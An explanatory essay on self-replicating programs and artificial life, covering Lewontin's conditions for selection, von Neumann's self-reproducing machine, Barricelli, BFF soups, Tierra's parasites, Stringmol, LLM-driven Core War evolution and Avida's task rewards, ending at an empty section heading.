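# Evolving digital life and the goals of its creators

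## Replicating software and what counts as its creator's goal

A computer program can copy itself. If some copies contain errors, and some of those errors change how fast a program copies itself, the population of programs will evolve much as a population of bacteria does. Researchers use the term "digital organisms" for self-copying programs that compete for memory or processor time. Most people who study them work in artificial life, a field that tries to build and simulate living systems in software, hardware and chemistry.

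Some people who build replicating software want to know how life began. Others hope that evolution will produce machines or programs too complicated for anyone to design by hand, but evolution keeps whatever leaves copies, which may not be what the builder wanted. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of a history of self-reproducing machines, also raises the possibility that evolving machines might come to act on "their own ends and desires", beyond any goal their designers set. To judge whether something like this has happened, we have to know which of several meanings of "goal" is intended, and that depends on how selection works.

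### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The population will evolve as long as all three principles hold.

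The third principle needs a small correction, because the trait has to be heritable, not fitness. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a generation in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, followed by a generation in which height makes no difference to reproduction. Fitness is not inherited in this case, but if height runs in families, the population still becomes taller. The conditions are therefore variation, heredity and differences in reproduction.

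A program can meet all the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Variation arises if the copying process occasionally flips a bit or swaps an instruction. Copying provides heredity almost automatically, because a copied file resembles its parent far more than it resembles a random file. Differences in reproduction appear as soon as one version copies itself in fewer steps than another, or an outside script copies some versions and deletes others.

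Lewontin's conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance and do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random. Copying need not be exact either. Some authors reserve the word "replicator" for things that pass on their structure faithfully, but it can cover anything that brings about copies of itself, so that its features can spread. Godfrey-Smith also sees no theoretical importance, within biology, in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. The same process occurs when a programmer picks the winners and when programs that copy themselves quickly crowd out slower ones on an unattended disk.

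Speed alone can do the selecting. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but type A splits in two after one day and type B after two days. The daily growth factor $\lambda$ of each type comes from the equation

$$1 = \sum_x \lambda^{-x}\, l(x)\, m(x)$$

where $l(x)$ is the chance of reaching age $x$ and $m(x)$ the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives $1 = 2/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 2$. For B it gives $1 = 2/\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Start with one of each, and after ten days there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs.

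Now suppose that A and B are two versions of a self-copying program, and that B is slower because it spends half its running time on a routine that is useful to its owner. The share of programs with the routine falls from half to 3 per cent, even though nobody set out to remove it.

### From von Neumann to artificial life

The idea of evolving machines is older than the computer. Within four years of *The Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter in a New Zealand newspaper that applied Darwin's theory to machines and concluded that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the theme through the following decades of novels and magazine stories. Nearly all of these were about what evolving machines would do to people, and few were about how such a machine might work.

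The mathematician John von Neumann supplied the working principle in the late 1940s. According to *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the history of self-reproducing machines, he saw self-reproduction as a means of getting machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and he drew on biology for a way to grow them. His design has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that carries an encoded description of a machine. The building unit reads the tape and constructs the machine it describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes the whole apparatus, the apparatus builds another of itself and equips it with a copy of the tape.

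The double use of the tape is the important step. If the description had to include a description of itself, that second description would need a third inside it, and so on without end. Copying the tape without interpreting it avoids this regress. It also gives the machine heredity and variation, since an accidental change to the tape passes to later generations.

Von Neumann worked out the design in detail for a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes state according to its neighbours. One machine with its tape would have taken up about 200,000 squares, far more than the computers of the day could handle. About forty years later, Pesavento described a working version, with some simplifications, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

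Von Neumann required a self-replicating machine to also be able to compute and to build anything a tape might describe, which excluded things that merely spread, such as crystals and stains. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives the example of red dye in water, whose colour turns up in more and more places, though nobody would call the dye a self-replicating organism. The paper also proves that a system able to carry out every possible computation may still have no room for a self-replicator. It constructs an automaton whose computing elements stop when they enter one another's territory, so they can compute but not multiply. Replication depends on the surroundings as much as on the replicator, and a program that copies itself with a single instruction relies on the underlying computer for nearly all of the work.

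Von Neumann wanted his machines to do useful work, and copying was the way to get it, but nothing in his design makes copying depend on that work. An error in the part of the tape that describes the task would leave a machine that does the task badly but reproduces as well as before.

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, was the first to run evolution on a computer. He came to von Neumann's group in Princeton in January 1953 and worked at night, when the machine wasn't being used for defence calculations. He used a row of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026), which reruns several of his experiments, reports that the row had 512 squares. In his earliest trials, which he did by hand on graph paper, a number copied itself as many squares away as its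 value, so a 3 put a 3 three squares to the right and a −2 put a −2 two squares to the left. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number replaced them, which served as a mutation.

This system had reproduction and heritable change, but it quickly became dull. Barricelli wrote that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". So he changed the rules to make each number depend on a helper to reproduce. The helper was another number in a particular nearby position, and it also determined where the copy went. Now only groups could keep reproducing. Groups formed, copied themselves, repaired damage, exchanged parts and replaced one another over thousands of generations. Some were parasites, replicators that use another's copying machinery or resources.

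Barricelli had given these groups no task. In 1959 and 1960, on a larger computer in New York, he tested whether he could breed them for one. When two groups competed for a square, they now played a game called Tac Tix, and the winner took the square. A stretch of sixteen numbers in each group served as its strategy. In several runs, the share of groups that played with any skill rose. But the results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that disrupted further improvement in its host. Barricelli wanted better players, but the system selected groups for occupying squares, and he could only hope that this would also improve their play.

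Few people followed him at the time. Artificial life became its own field in the late 1980s, when the American computer scientist Christopher Langton named it and organised its first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987. A few years later, the ecologist Tom Ray made self-copying programs the field's best-known subject with a system called Tierra.

### Models of life, or living things

Langton hoped that computer models of living things would one day be good enough to "become examples of life themselves". Not everyone in the field claims so much. In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, the philosopher Eric Olson (1997) describes weak artificial life as the claim that simulations can teach biologists about living things, including kinds that nobody has found. Strong artificial life is the claim that people can use computers to create something literally alive. That might be a robot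 or a chemical creature in a test tube, so Olson separates out the boldest version, that programming alone is enough, which would have to be true for digital organisms to be alive.

Olson complains that defenders of this view have not settled which thing is supposed to be alive. It can hardly be the abstract program, which copyright protects, because an abstract pattern never changes, while living things grow, metabolise and die. If it is a physical object, it must be a spidery arrangement of metal and silicon inside the computer, which comes to life when the program starts and becomes a corpse when it stops. Olson finds this strange, but he does not call it absurd and thinks it is the most defensible reading.

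The question of goals does not depend on who is right. Lewontin's conditions do not include being alive, and he himself applied them to bare molecules. In the experiments he cites, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and some of them took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. Without the chemical, both the mutant and the original doubled every minute, but with it the mutant took 2.0 minutes and the original 4.1. Someone who denies that RNA in a tube is alive still has to admit that it evolved. Likewise, self-copying programs can fill a disk whether or not they count as alive.

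### Three meanings of "goal"

In an invented case, a company's shared disk keeps filling up, and an engineer decides to breed programs that free space. She writes a few hundred small ones and runs each for a minute on a test copy of the disk. A script counts the bytes each one frees, copies the best scorers with random changes to their code, and deletes the rest.

Her intended goal is what she wants the system to achieve, which is to free disk space without losing anybody's work. The selection criterion is what determines which variants leave copies, and here it is the number of bytes freed. She left out the need to keep everybody's work because it was too obvious to write down. An evolved goal would be an aim represented inside an evolved program that guides the program's choices. Her first programs have no such goal, and their descendants may never acquire one.

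After several hundred generations, a variant appears that stores the disk's many nearly identical log files as one file and a list of differences. It frees more space than the engineer thought possible, without losing any data. This is an unforeseen service, because the program achieves its creator's goal by means the creator did not expect.

In another run, a variant deletes the users' files. It scores even better than the clever compressor, and would displace it in direct competition, because a deleted file takes up less room than a compressed one. The script is working exactly as the engineer wrote it, but the variant is gaming the criterion. The scores look like those of a great success, so she has to inspect the disk to detect the problem.

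In the third possibility, a chance mutation makes a program write its own code onto the real disk, outside the test area. The script neither makes nor scores these copies. The fastest copiers become the most common, and any code that still frees space now burdens them without helping them reproduce, like the useful routine in type B above. In time the lineage loses that code and the disk fills up with copies. This is goal replacement, in which a lineage stops pursuing the intended goal because variants that don't pursue it reproduce as well or better.

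The engineer needs a different remedy for each problem. She can stop the deletion of files by changing the script, for example by subtracting points for every missing file, because the script still decides which programs leave copies. A better script will not stop the runaway copies, because survival on the disk has become the selection criterion without anyone choosing it. She has to stop the copying itself. According to *The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of the same history, many designers of self-reproducing factories try to keep evolution out of their machines altogether, because it might lead to behaviour that nobody anticipated.

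All of this depends on the creator's goal. A biologist who set up the same disk to watch self-copying programs spread would consider the third outcome a success.

The programs filling the disk behave as if they want to survive, as biological and computer viruses do. But their code may contain only a loop that writes a copy and starts again, with no representation of survival, of the disk or of any future state that the loop is supposed to bring about. The economist Alfred Marshall made this point in a talk he wrote in about 1867 for a Cambridge discussion club. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences, so that the ones best suited to their surroundings get fuel most easily and run longest. Natural selection among them, he wrote in a passage that Taylor and Dorin quote, "involves only purely mechanical agencies". The programs appear to have a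 purpose because variants that behaved otherwise left fewer copies or none.

Evolution can also produce agents that represent their goals, as many animals do. These agents differ from the replicating program in how they respond to obstacles. An animal that finds its usual path to food blocked may look for another, but if the engineer write-protects her disk, the copying loop fails in the same way every time it runs. A mutant may eventually get past the protection, but only by luck, without any program in the lineage having looked for a way to do it.

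## How self-copying programs arise and exploit one another

The copying loop on the engineer's disk came from a mutation in code she had written. Self-copying programs can also arise where nobody has written any code. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated memory with random bytes and ran them as programs. In many runs, the memory filled with copies of a program that had not been there at the start.

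### Replicators that nobody wrote

The main experiment uses BFF, a modified form of the programming language Brainfuck. Brainfuck is known for having only eight commands, and BFF has ten. Four move two pointers, or "heads", left and right along a string of bytes. Two increase or decrease the byte under the first head by one. Two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and the last two are brackets that open and close a loop. A BFF program has no input or output. It can only read and write the string it consists of, so it often changes itself as it runs. Of the 256 possible byte values, ten are commands, zero is used to end loops, and the rest do nothing when the computer reaches them.

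The researchers start with a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes, and then repeat three steps:

1. Pick two strings at random and join them end to end.
2. Run the result as a single program until it stops or the computer has read 8,192 characters.
3. Cut it in the middle and return both halves to the soup in whatever state they are now in.

One round of such encounters across the soup is an epoch. The researchers never add or remove strings, and they use no script to score them. But if the first string of a pair happens to contain a loop that copies the string over its partner, two copies return to the soup instead of one, and each can overwrite the next string it is paired with.

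One replicator from these runs has a loop that copies a byte, then moves the reading head one way and the writing head the other. This writes the program backwards, but the program is a palindrome, so the copy is exact.

To find out whether copies have taken over, the researchers compress the soup. Their measure for a string $s$ of length $n$ is

$$C(s) = H(s) - \frac{K(s)}{n}$$

where $H(s)$ is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes, which is high when all byte values are about equally common, and $K(s)$ is the length of the shortest description of the whole string. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the size of a compressed file stands in for it. In random noise the two terms cancel out. In a soup full of copies the second term almost vanishes, because the compressor can store one copy and refer back to it, and $C$ jumps.

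Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. These runs included a background mutation rate of 0.024 per cent, which changed bytes at random, but replicators took over about as often when the researchers switched mutation off. When they also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so that no new randomness entered after the start, the share rose to about half.

Few runs seem to have started with a replicator already in the soup. One present from the beginning should have spread early, yet only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs. That is long enough for a replicator to spread, because when the researchers planted a single hand-written one in the soup, it took over in 22 per cent of runs of the same length. It did not take over more often because a lone replicator dies easily. Half the time it lands on the right-hand side of a pair, where the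 other string runs first and may overwrite it.

In one run, the researchers gave every byte a tag that recorded where it came from. They used the tags to trace the first replicator to the encounter that produced it, in epoch 2,354. This replicator did not tolerate zeros, which then spread through the soup before a new family of replicators took over.

Other languages gave different results. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can be a complete replicator, replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In a simulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor, several generations of replicators displaced one another. The early ones copied themselves by pushing values onto the processor's stack, and later ones used its built-in instructions for copying whole blocks of memory. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicator appeared. The shortest one that the researchers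 could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator, but the soup still stayed random through billions of executions. Hand-written replicators spread readily in both versions. Replicators can therefore work in SUBLEQ, unlike in the automaton of Cotler and colleagues, but they seem very unlikely to arise there unaided.

### A simpler explanation

In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. But compression detects a replicator only after it has spread, so the experiments could not separate its first appearance from its takeover. Knierim, Versari and colleagues separated the two in *BFF* (2026). Two of the 2024 researchers took part in this work, which undercuts some of their earlier claims.

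The new study tests each program directly by joining it to random noise and running the pair. It then takes whatever fills the second half as the next parent and joins that to fresh noise. After five generations, it counts how many of the 64 bytes are preserved in at least three of nine parallel trials. If at least 48 are, it classes the program as a replicator. The test allows a few bytes to differ because many bytes in a replicator do nothing.

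With this test, Knierim and colleagues could measure how many programs one has to examine before finding the first replicator, and whether searching the soup takes fewer than sampling strings at random.

| Where the programs come from | Programs tested before the first replicator (average) |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
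| Random strings, bytes as frequent as those the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, half of the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads one program length apart, so they start at matching places in the two strings.

The soup finds replicators about six times faster than blind sampling, but most of this advantage seems to come from its mix of bytes. Only ten of the 256 byte values do anything, so a typical random string contains few commands. Drawing random strings with the soup's mix of bytes finds replicators three times faster than running the soup, and a crude rule that makes half the bytes commands is even faster. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to search for replicators.

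The comparison favors random sampling a little. Somebody who knew the language chose the better byte mixes, or measured them in a soup close to a takeover, while the soup itself started from uniform noise. The soup also changes only one or two bytes in a hundred at each encounter, whereas random sampling replaces all of them. When Knierim and colleagues mutated strings at a rate of one byte in a hundred, the search took 440 million programs with uniform bytes and 19 million with the soup's mix, both far worse than the soup. It took 4.1 million when half the bytes were commands and about 1 million when the value 64 was also included, so slow mutation can beat the soup, but only if somebody supplies a good mix of bytes.

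Knierim and colleagues tested whether replicators grow out of smaller pieces that earlier encounters have copied and joined. They cancelled any encounter that joined copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, and were somewhat slower to do so only when the limit was very strict. Even when the researchers forbade copying altogether, so that programs could change only by adding and subtracting one, 40 per cent of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs. However, the soups under these restrictions did not fill up with copies.

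Much of the 2024 result still holds. Replicators do arise without anyone writing them or scoring the programs, and mutation isn't necessary. Luck at the start is still a poor explanation, because with one replicator in 29 million random strings, only about one soup in 220 would begin with one. Replicators also still need encounters to spread, since a string that mutates by itself can become a replicator but has nothing to write its copies onto. But the suggestion that encounters build replicators in some way that chance could not no longer holds. A language produces replicators readily if short self-copying programs are common among its strings, which also fits the failure of SUBLEQ.

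### Tierra

Tom Ray was interested in what happens after the first replicator. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes his system, Tierra, in detail. Ray wrote its first self-copying program by hand and hoped that the program's descendants would diversify as animals did in the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of new body plans appeared in a geologically short time. He set the programs no task, arguing that a score written in advance is a form of artificial selection, which "can never be as creative as natural selection".

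Ray ran the programs on a simulated computer, partly because he feared that evolving code on a real one might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He also needed a language in which mutated programs could still work, because nearly every random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that doesn't. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and its programs refer to places in memory by pattern, not by numerical address. Two of the instructions, here written 0 and 1, serve only as markers. A jump to the pattern 0011 makes the computer search outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1100, and continue from there. The search can extend beyond the program that started it.

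The memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor and receives a slice of running time in turn. It can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere.

If programs were never deleted, the memory would soon fill up and copying would stop. A routine that Ray called the reaper therefore starts deleting programs when memory is about 80 per cent full. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper deletes the one at the top. A program moves up the queue when it makes errors and down when it successfully executes certain difficult instructions, so old and faulty programs are generally deleted first.

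Mutation comes from three sources. The system flips a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions the programs execute. It flips bits more often in new copies, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally give slightly wrong results, such as adding two instead of one.

Ray's first program, the ancestor, has 80 instructions, of which 48 are markers. It finds the patterns at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that length and calls its copying routine, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time. When the copy is complete, the program divides. The offspring gets its own processor, and the parent starts on the next copy. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. After about 400,000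 instructions have been executed, some 375 programs fill the memory.

#### Parasites and their hosts

Ray's best-known parasite can arise from a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the pattern 1100. If the third marker changes, the pattern becomes 1110, which also marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore finds its end too early, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and copies only those, so its offspring has no copying routine.

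The short program cannot reproduce by itself. When it calls for a copying routine, the computer searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 or 400 instructions away, and often finds a neighbour's. The short program's processor then runs the neighbour's code and makes another 45-instruction program. The neighbour loses nothing directly, but it now competes for memory with a program that takes about half as long to copy. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

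Parasites can't replace their hosts, because they need the hosts' code to copy themselves. When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copying routine within reach, make errors, and rise in the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the parasites follow. Ray switched off mutation to study this and found that the two populations rose and fell in the same kind of cycle as predators and prey.

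With mutation on, the hosts also changed, and programs of 79 instructions appeared that resisted the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray put one such parasite between two resistant hosts, it reproduced for a while and then died out. Systems dominated by these hosts could keep parasites out for long periods, but parasites of 51 instructions sometimes got in. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length against one resistant host, and only one could live alongside it.

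Other hosts, called hyperparasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor after it finishes copying. It then loads the hyperparasite's own location and length into that processor, which makes copies of the hyperparasite from then on. In Ray's runs, the hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction.

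In a population of close relatives, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others of their kind. At one point in its cycle, such a program jumps to a pattern at the end of its neighbour, and the computer continues past that end into the beginning of the first program. This arrangement makes the programs shorter, but it also lets a program of 27 instructions that sits between two of them capture the jump and use the processor to copy itself.

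Parasites also kept the community more varied. Ray had 20 size classes of self-sufficient programs compete with one another, and eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with one parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite.

#### What Ray hoped for and what he got

"Innovation was the surprising thing," Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, and said he'd had no idea that Tierra would produce such types of program. He had wanted structures that he had not designed, so the parasites served his goal.

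Much of the evolution was nevertheless towards shorter programs. The smallest self-sufficient program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Larger programs did evolve when Ray changed how the system allocated running time. One run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. In runs that favoured neither large nor small programs, long periods of little change were followed by jumps to lengths between about 400 and 800. The communities in two of these runs later died out, probably because the longer programs accumulated more copying errors than they could survive.

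Within several days, Tierra's archive held over 29,000 self-replicating types in more than 300 sizes. But almost all the novelty was in how programs got themselves copied, and Ray described the result as "still falling far short of the Cambrian explosion". Whether such a system eventually runs out of new forms is disputed.

In Tierra, a program succeeds by leaving copies before the reaper removes it, and how it can do that depends on the other programs present. Copying quickly is enough while the ancestor is alone, but once parasites exist, a program may do better by resisting or capturing them. In Ray's words, the programs "invent their own fitness functions". He cites the theorist Peter Cariani, who warned that devices with evolving criteria would not be useful for our purposes, because their criteria might well diverge from ours.

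### Why parasites keep coming back

Tierra's parasites depend on its memory letting any program run another's code. But parasitism also appears under quite different rules, as it did among Barricelli's numbers. A later system, Stringmol, shows why parasitism is so hard to avoid.

Stringmol is an artificial chemistry whose molecules are short programs, called strings, that copy one another rather than themselves. When two strings bind, one of them runs and may copy the other, much as some RNA molecules are thought to have copied one another before cells existed. A string that loses its copying code but can still bind will be copied without copying others. It is also shorter, so copying it takes less time. A replicator can therefore become a parasite just by losing part of its program, and it benefits immediately.

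If every string can meet every other, parasites can wipe out the replicators and then die out themselves. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, placed the strings on a grid where each could meet only its immediate neighbours. Replicators then spread in waves into empty squares while parasites gathered behind them. The empty squares gave the replicators room to escape, but 12 of the 20 runs died out anyway. The other eight were still going after two million time steps.

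The population grew in the surviving runs, as one would expect if the replicators were becoming faster. Programs got shorter at first in all but one run, but reaction times hardly fell. In the second half of the runs, program lengths and reaction times mostly increased.

Part of the explanation is a change that Hickinbotham and colleagues call self-scan. Before copying its partner, the replicator writes its own code over itself, which leaves it unchanged unless a mutation occurs. This reduces the parasites' advantage. Suppose a replicator has 60 instructions, a parasite has 20, and each instruction takes one step to copy. The parasite can be copied three times as fast. If the replicator first spends 60 steps scanning itself, copying another replicator takes 120 steps and copying the parasite takes 80, so the parasite is copied only one and a half times as fast. The scan also roughly doubles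 the mutation rate, because every rewritten instruction is another chance for an error.

A second change affected binding. The seed replicators bind through two different patterns that match each other, so a parasite that carries only one of them cannot bind to another parasite. Later replicators bind through a pattern that matches itself. Parasites that use this pattern also bind to each other, and they are not copied while bound together.

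The most elaborate defences work like a password. In one run that Hickinbotham and colleagues followed closely, a replicator evolved that passes control to its partner before copying it. If the partner is the same kind of replicator, its code passes control back and copying begins. A short parasite lacks that code, so it is not copied and remains in an unproductive reaction.

This defence did not last, because the next parasites came from the replicators themselves. A replicator that loses its copying code but keeps the code for handing back control already passes the check, so parasites did not have to evolve a way round each new defence over many generations. Hickinbotham and colleagues found hardly any lasting parasite lineages. The replicators evolved further checks until a parasite had to carry nearly as much code as a replicator, and so was hardly faster to copy. At that point only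 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasitism.

Once the defences had made parasites rare, replicators without the extra checks took over because they copied faster, and parasites returned. Parasites are therefore hard to eradicate permanently in such a system, since the code that keeps them out slows copying and brings no benefit when they are absent.

Hickinbotham and colleagues argue that parasitism allows complexity to grow here. Selection for fast copying alone would shorten programs, while parasites make it worthwhile to carry code that does something else. They also suggest that evolution might later put such code to new uses, though their runs don't show this. The complexity they did observe was better protection for copying. In all the runs, programs slowed down, bound differently and sent control through the partner, but the full sequence of defence, near-eradication and relapse comes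 from the single run they describe in detail.

### Core War and Digital Red Queen

People can also write programs to compete with one another. Core War, a game that A. K. Dewdney presented in *Scientific American* in 1984, puts two or more programs, called warriors, into the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is usually a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the computer carries out one instruction for each warrior in turn. Unlike in Tierra, any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior dies when all its processes have hit an instruction that ends them, and the last warrior running wins.

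Players have developed several kinds of fighting program. A bomber scatters lethal instructions through memory, a replicator copies itself to many places so that some copies survive, and a scanner searches for the enemy before attacking. Some strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Ray doubted that Core War programs would evolve. By his count, Core War has about $10^{11}$ different instructions, because they include numbers and addressing modes, while Tierra has 32. A random change is also very likely to break a Core War program. Others later evolved such programs through random changes, but their success was mostly limited to small memories. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text and code, offer a way around the problem because the changes they make are not random.

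Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, as the source of mutations. The team, from MIT and the company Sakana AI, gave the model a short manual for the game's language and asked it to write new warriors or improve existing ones. A warrior it wrote in one attempt beat, on average, only 1.7 per cent of the human-written warriors in the test. Picking the best of eight attempts separately for each opponent raised this to only 22.1 per cent.

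Selection made up for much of this. The researchers sorted warriors into a grid by how many processes they started and how much memory they touched, and kept the best warrior in each cell. A script picked one of these at random, had the model rewrite it, and ran the result in battle. If the new warrior scored higher than the one in its cell, it replaced it. The grid preserved different styles of play, which matters because a poor warrior of an unusual kind may be a step towards a good one. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell.

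The score rewards staying alive and killing rivals. In a battle of $N$ warriors over $T$ time steps, the warriors still running at each step share $N/T$ points equally. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

In a first experiment, the team evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written warriors, 89.1 per cent lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one. But the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9 per cent of the human-written ones. Most had specialised in defeating the opponent they evolved against.

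In the second experiment, each round evolves a new warrior against all the winners of earlier rounds. The method is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for species that must keep adapting because their rivals do. The researchers ran this process from 96 different human-written starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 other human-written warriors that had played no part in selection. Over the rounds, winners could on average beat or tie a larger share of these 317. One warrior, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80.13 per cent of them.

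The number of trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A also fell by 77 per cent when each new warrior faced the winners of the last ten rounds instead of only the latest winner.

Winners from separate runs also developed increasingly similar records against the human-written warriors, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in insects and mammals. The trend is weak and shows up only across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The warriors that did best generally started many processes, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every one of them.

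A warrior that copies itself all over the memory replicates within the battle, but those copies do not carry it into the next round, whereas in Tierra a program's copies are its descendants. The script selects warriors for the next round by comparing scores, as the engineer's script did, so copying spreads through the lineage only because it helps a warrior stay alive.

The opponents in Digital Red Queen cannot respond either, because a warrior stays fixed once it has won its round, while later ones evolve to beat it. In Tierra, hosts and parasites changed at the same time. Kumar and colleagues propose letting many warriors evolve together in a shared memory. Like Tierra's programs, these would run only on a simulated machine, in a language that no real computer executes directly.

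## Tying reproduction to a useful task

Type B, the self-copying program that spent half its running time on work for its owner, lost to type A because the work slowed its copying. The owner could change the outcome by giving more processor time to programs that carry out the work routine. With twice as much time as A, B copies itself as often as A does. With more than twice as much, B takes over, and the routine spreads with it.

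Avida, a software platform for evolving digital organisms, works on this principle. Discover (2005) describes how the physicist Chris Adami set out in the late 1990s to evolve programs that could add. He gave the programs numbers at regular intervals and sped up reproduction a little for those that read one number, more for those that read two, and most for those that added them. Within six months his organisms could add. Some of their methods were obvious, but others seemed to him "completely insane".

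### How Avida pays for work

Avida's organisms copy themselves one instruction at a time on simulated processors, much as Tierra's do, and copying errors cause most mutations. They live on a grid of 3,600 cells, each of which holds at most one organism. A new organism goes into its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, and kills any organism already there.

Avida gives each organism processor time in proportion to the length of its program, which offsets much of the advantage that short programs had in Tierra. It then multiplies this share by a reward for every logic function the organism performs. A logic function turns one or two strings of bits into another string. NOT, for example, flips every bit, while EQU ("equals") compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction in Avida's language is "nand", which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere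 else, so organisms have to build all the other functions from it.

The reward is $2^n$, where $n$ is the smallest number of nand operations that the function requires. NOT needs one, so it doubles an organism's processor time. EQU is the hardest of the nine rewarded functions and needs five, so it multiplies processor time by 32. An organism's expected rate of reproduction is

$$w = \frac{L}{E} \times M$$

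where $L$ is the length of its program, $E$ the number of instructions it executes to produce one offspring, and $M$ the product of its rewards. An organism that performs all nine functions has an $M$ of $2^{25}$, or about 33.5 million. Improvements in copying can't come close to that.

The system rewards an organism for computing a function only if all 32 bits of the output are correct. It rewards each function only once in an organism's life, so an organism can't build up rewards by repeating an easy one.

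### The evolution of EQU

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used these rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution produces features that depend on many parts at once. They started 50 populations from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logic function. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself. EQU evolved in 23 of the populations.

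In the population the researchers followed most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it, most by less than 3 per cent but two by more than half. One of those two destroyed the organism's ability to perform the simple NAND function, and the next mutation produced EQU. To find out whether this was a coincidence, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU. The organism lost EQU, which showed that the function depended on the harmful mutation. In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

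That first EQU organism had 60 instructions. Deleting any one of 35 of them destroyed the function, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. Evolution had assembled EQU largely from parts that earlier rewards had preserved.

When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they went through an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. They went through more because their programs were shorter and their generations faster. No particular simpler function was essential, however. In another set of experiments, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of these functions at a time, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent), compared with 46 per cent in the original experiment. The difference may be due to chance.

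Someone who wants a hard task done may therefore have to reward easier ones that are of no use in themselves. How the system rewards tasks also matters. According to Discover, Ofria later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that organisms process, so the reward for each task fell as more organisms performed it. Every trial produced EQU, in about a fifth of the time. He suspected that the limit helped because it allowed several specialised kinds of organism to coexist, which gave evolution more starting points.

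Once EQU had evolved in the population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, it lasted to the end of the experiment, because mutants that lost it reproduced far more slowly. But in 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful without the reward for EQU, usually because it broke another function or made copying less efficient.

### Work and copying from random bytes

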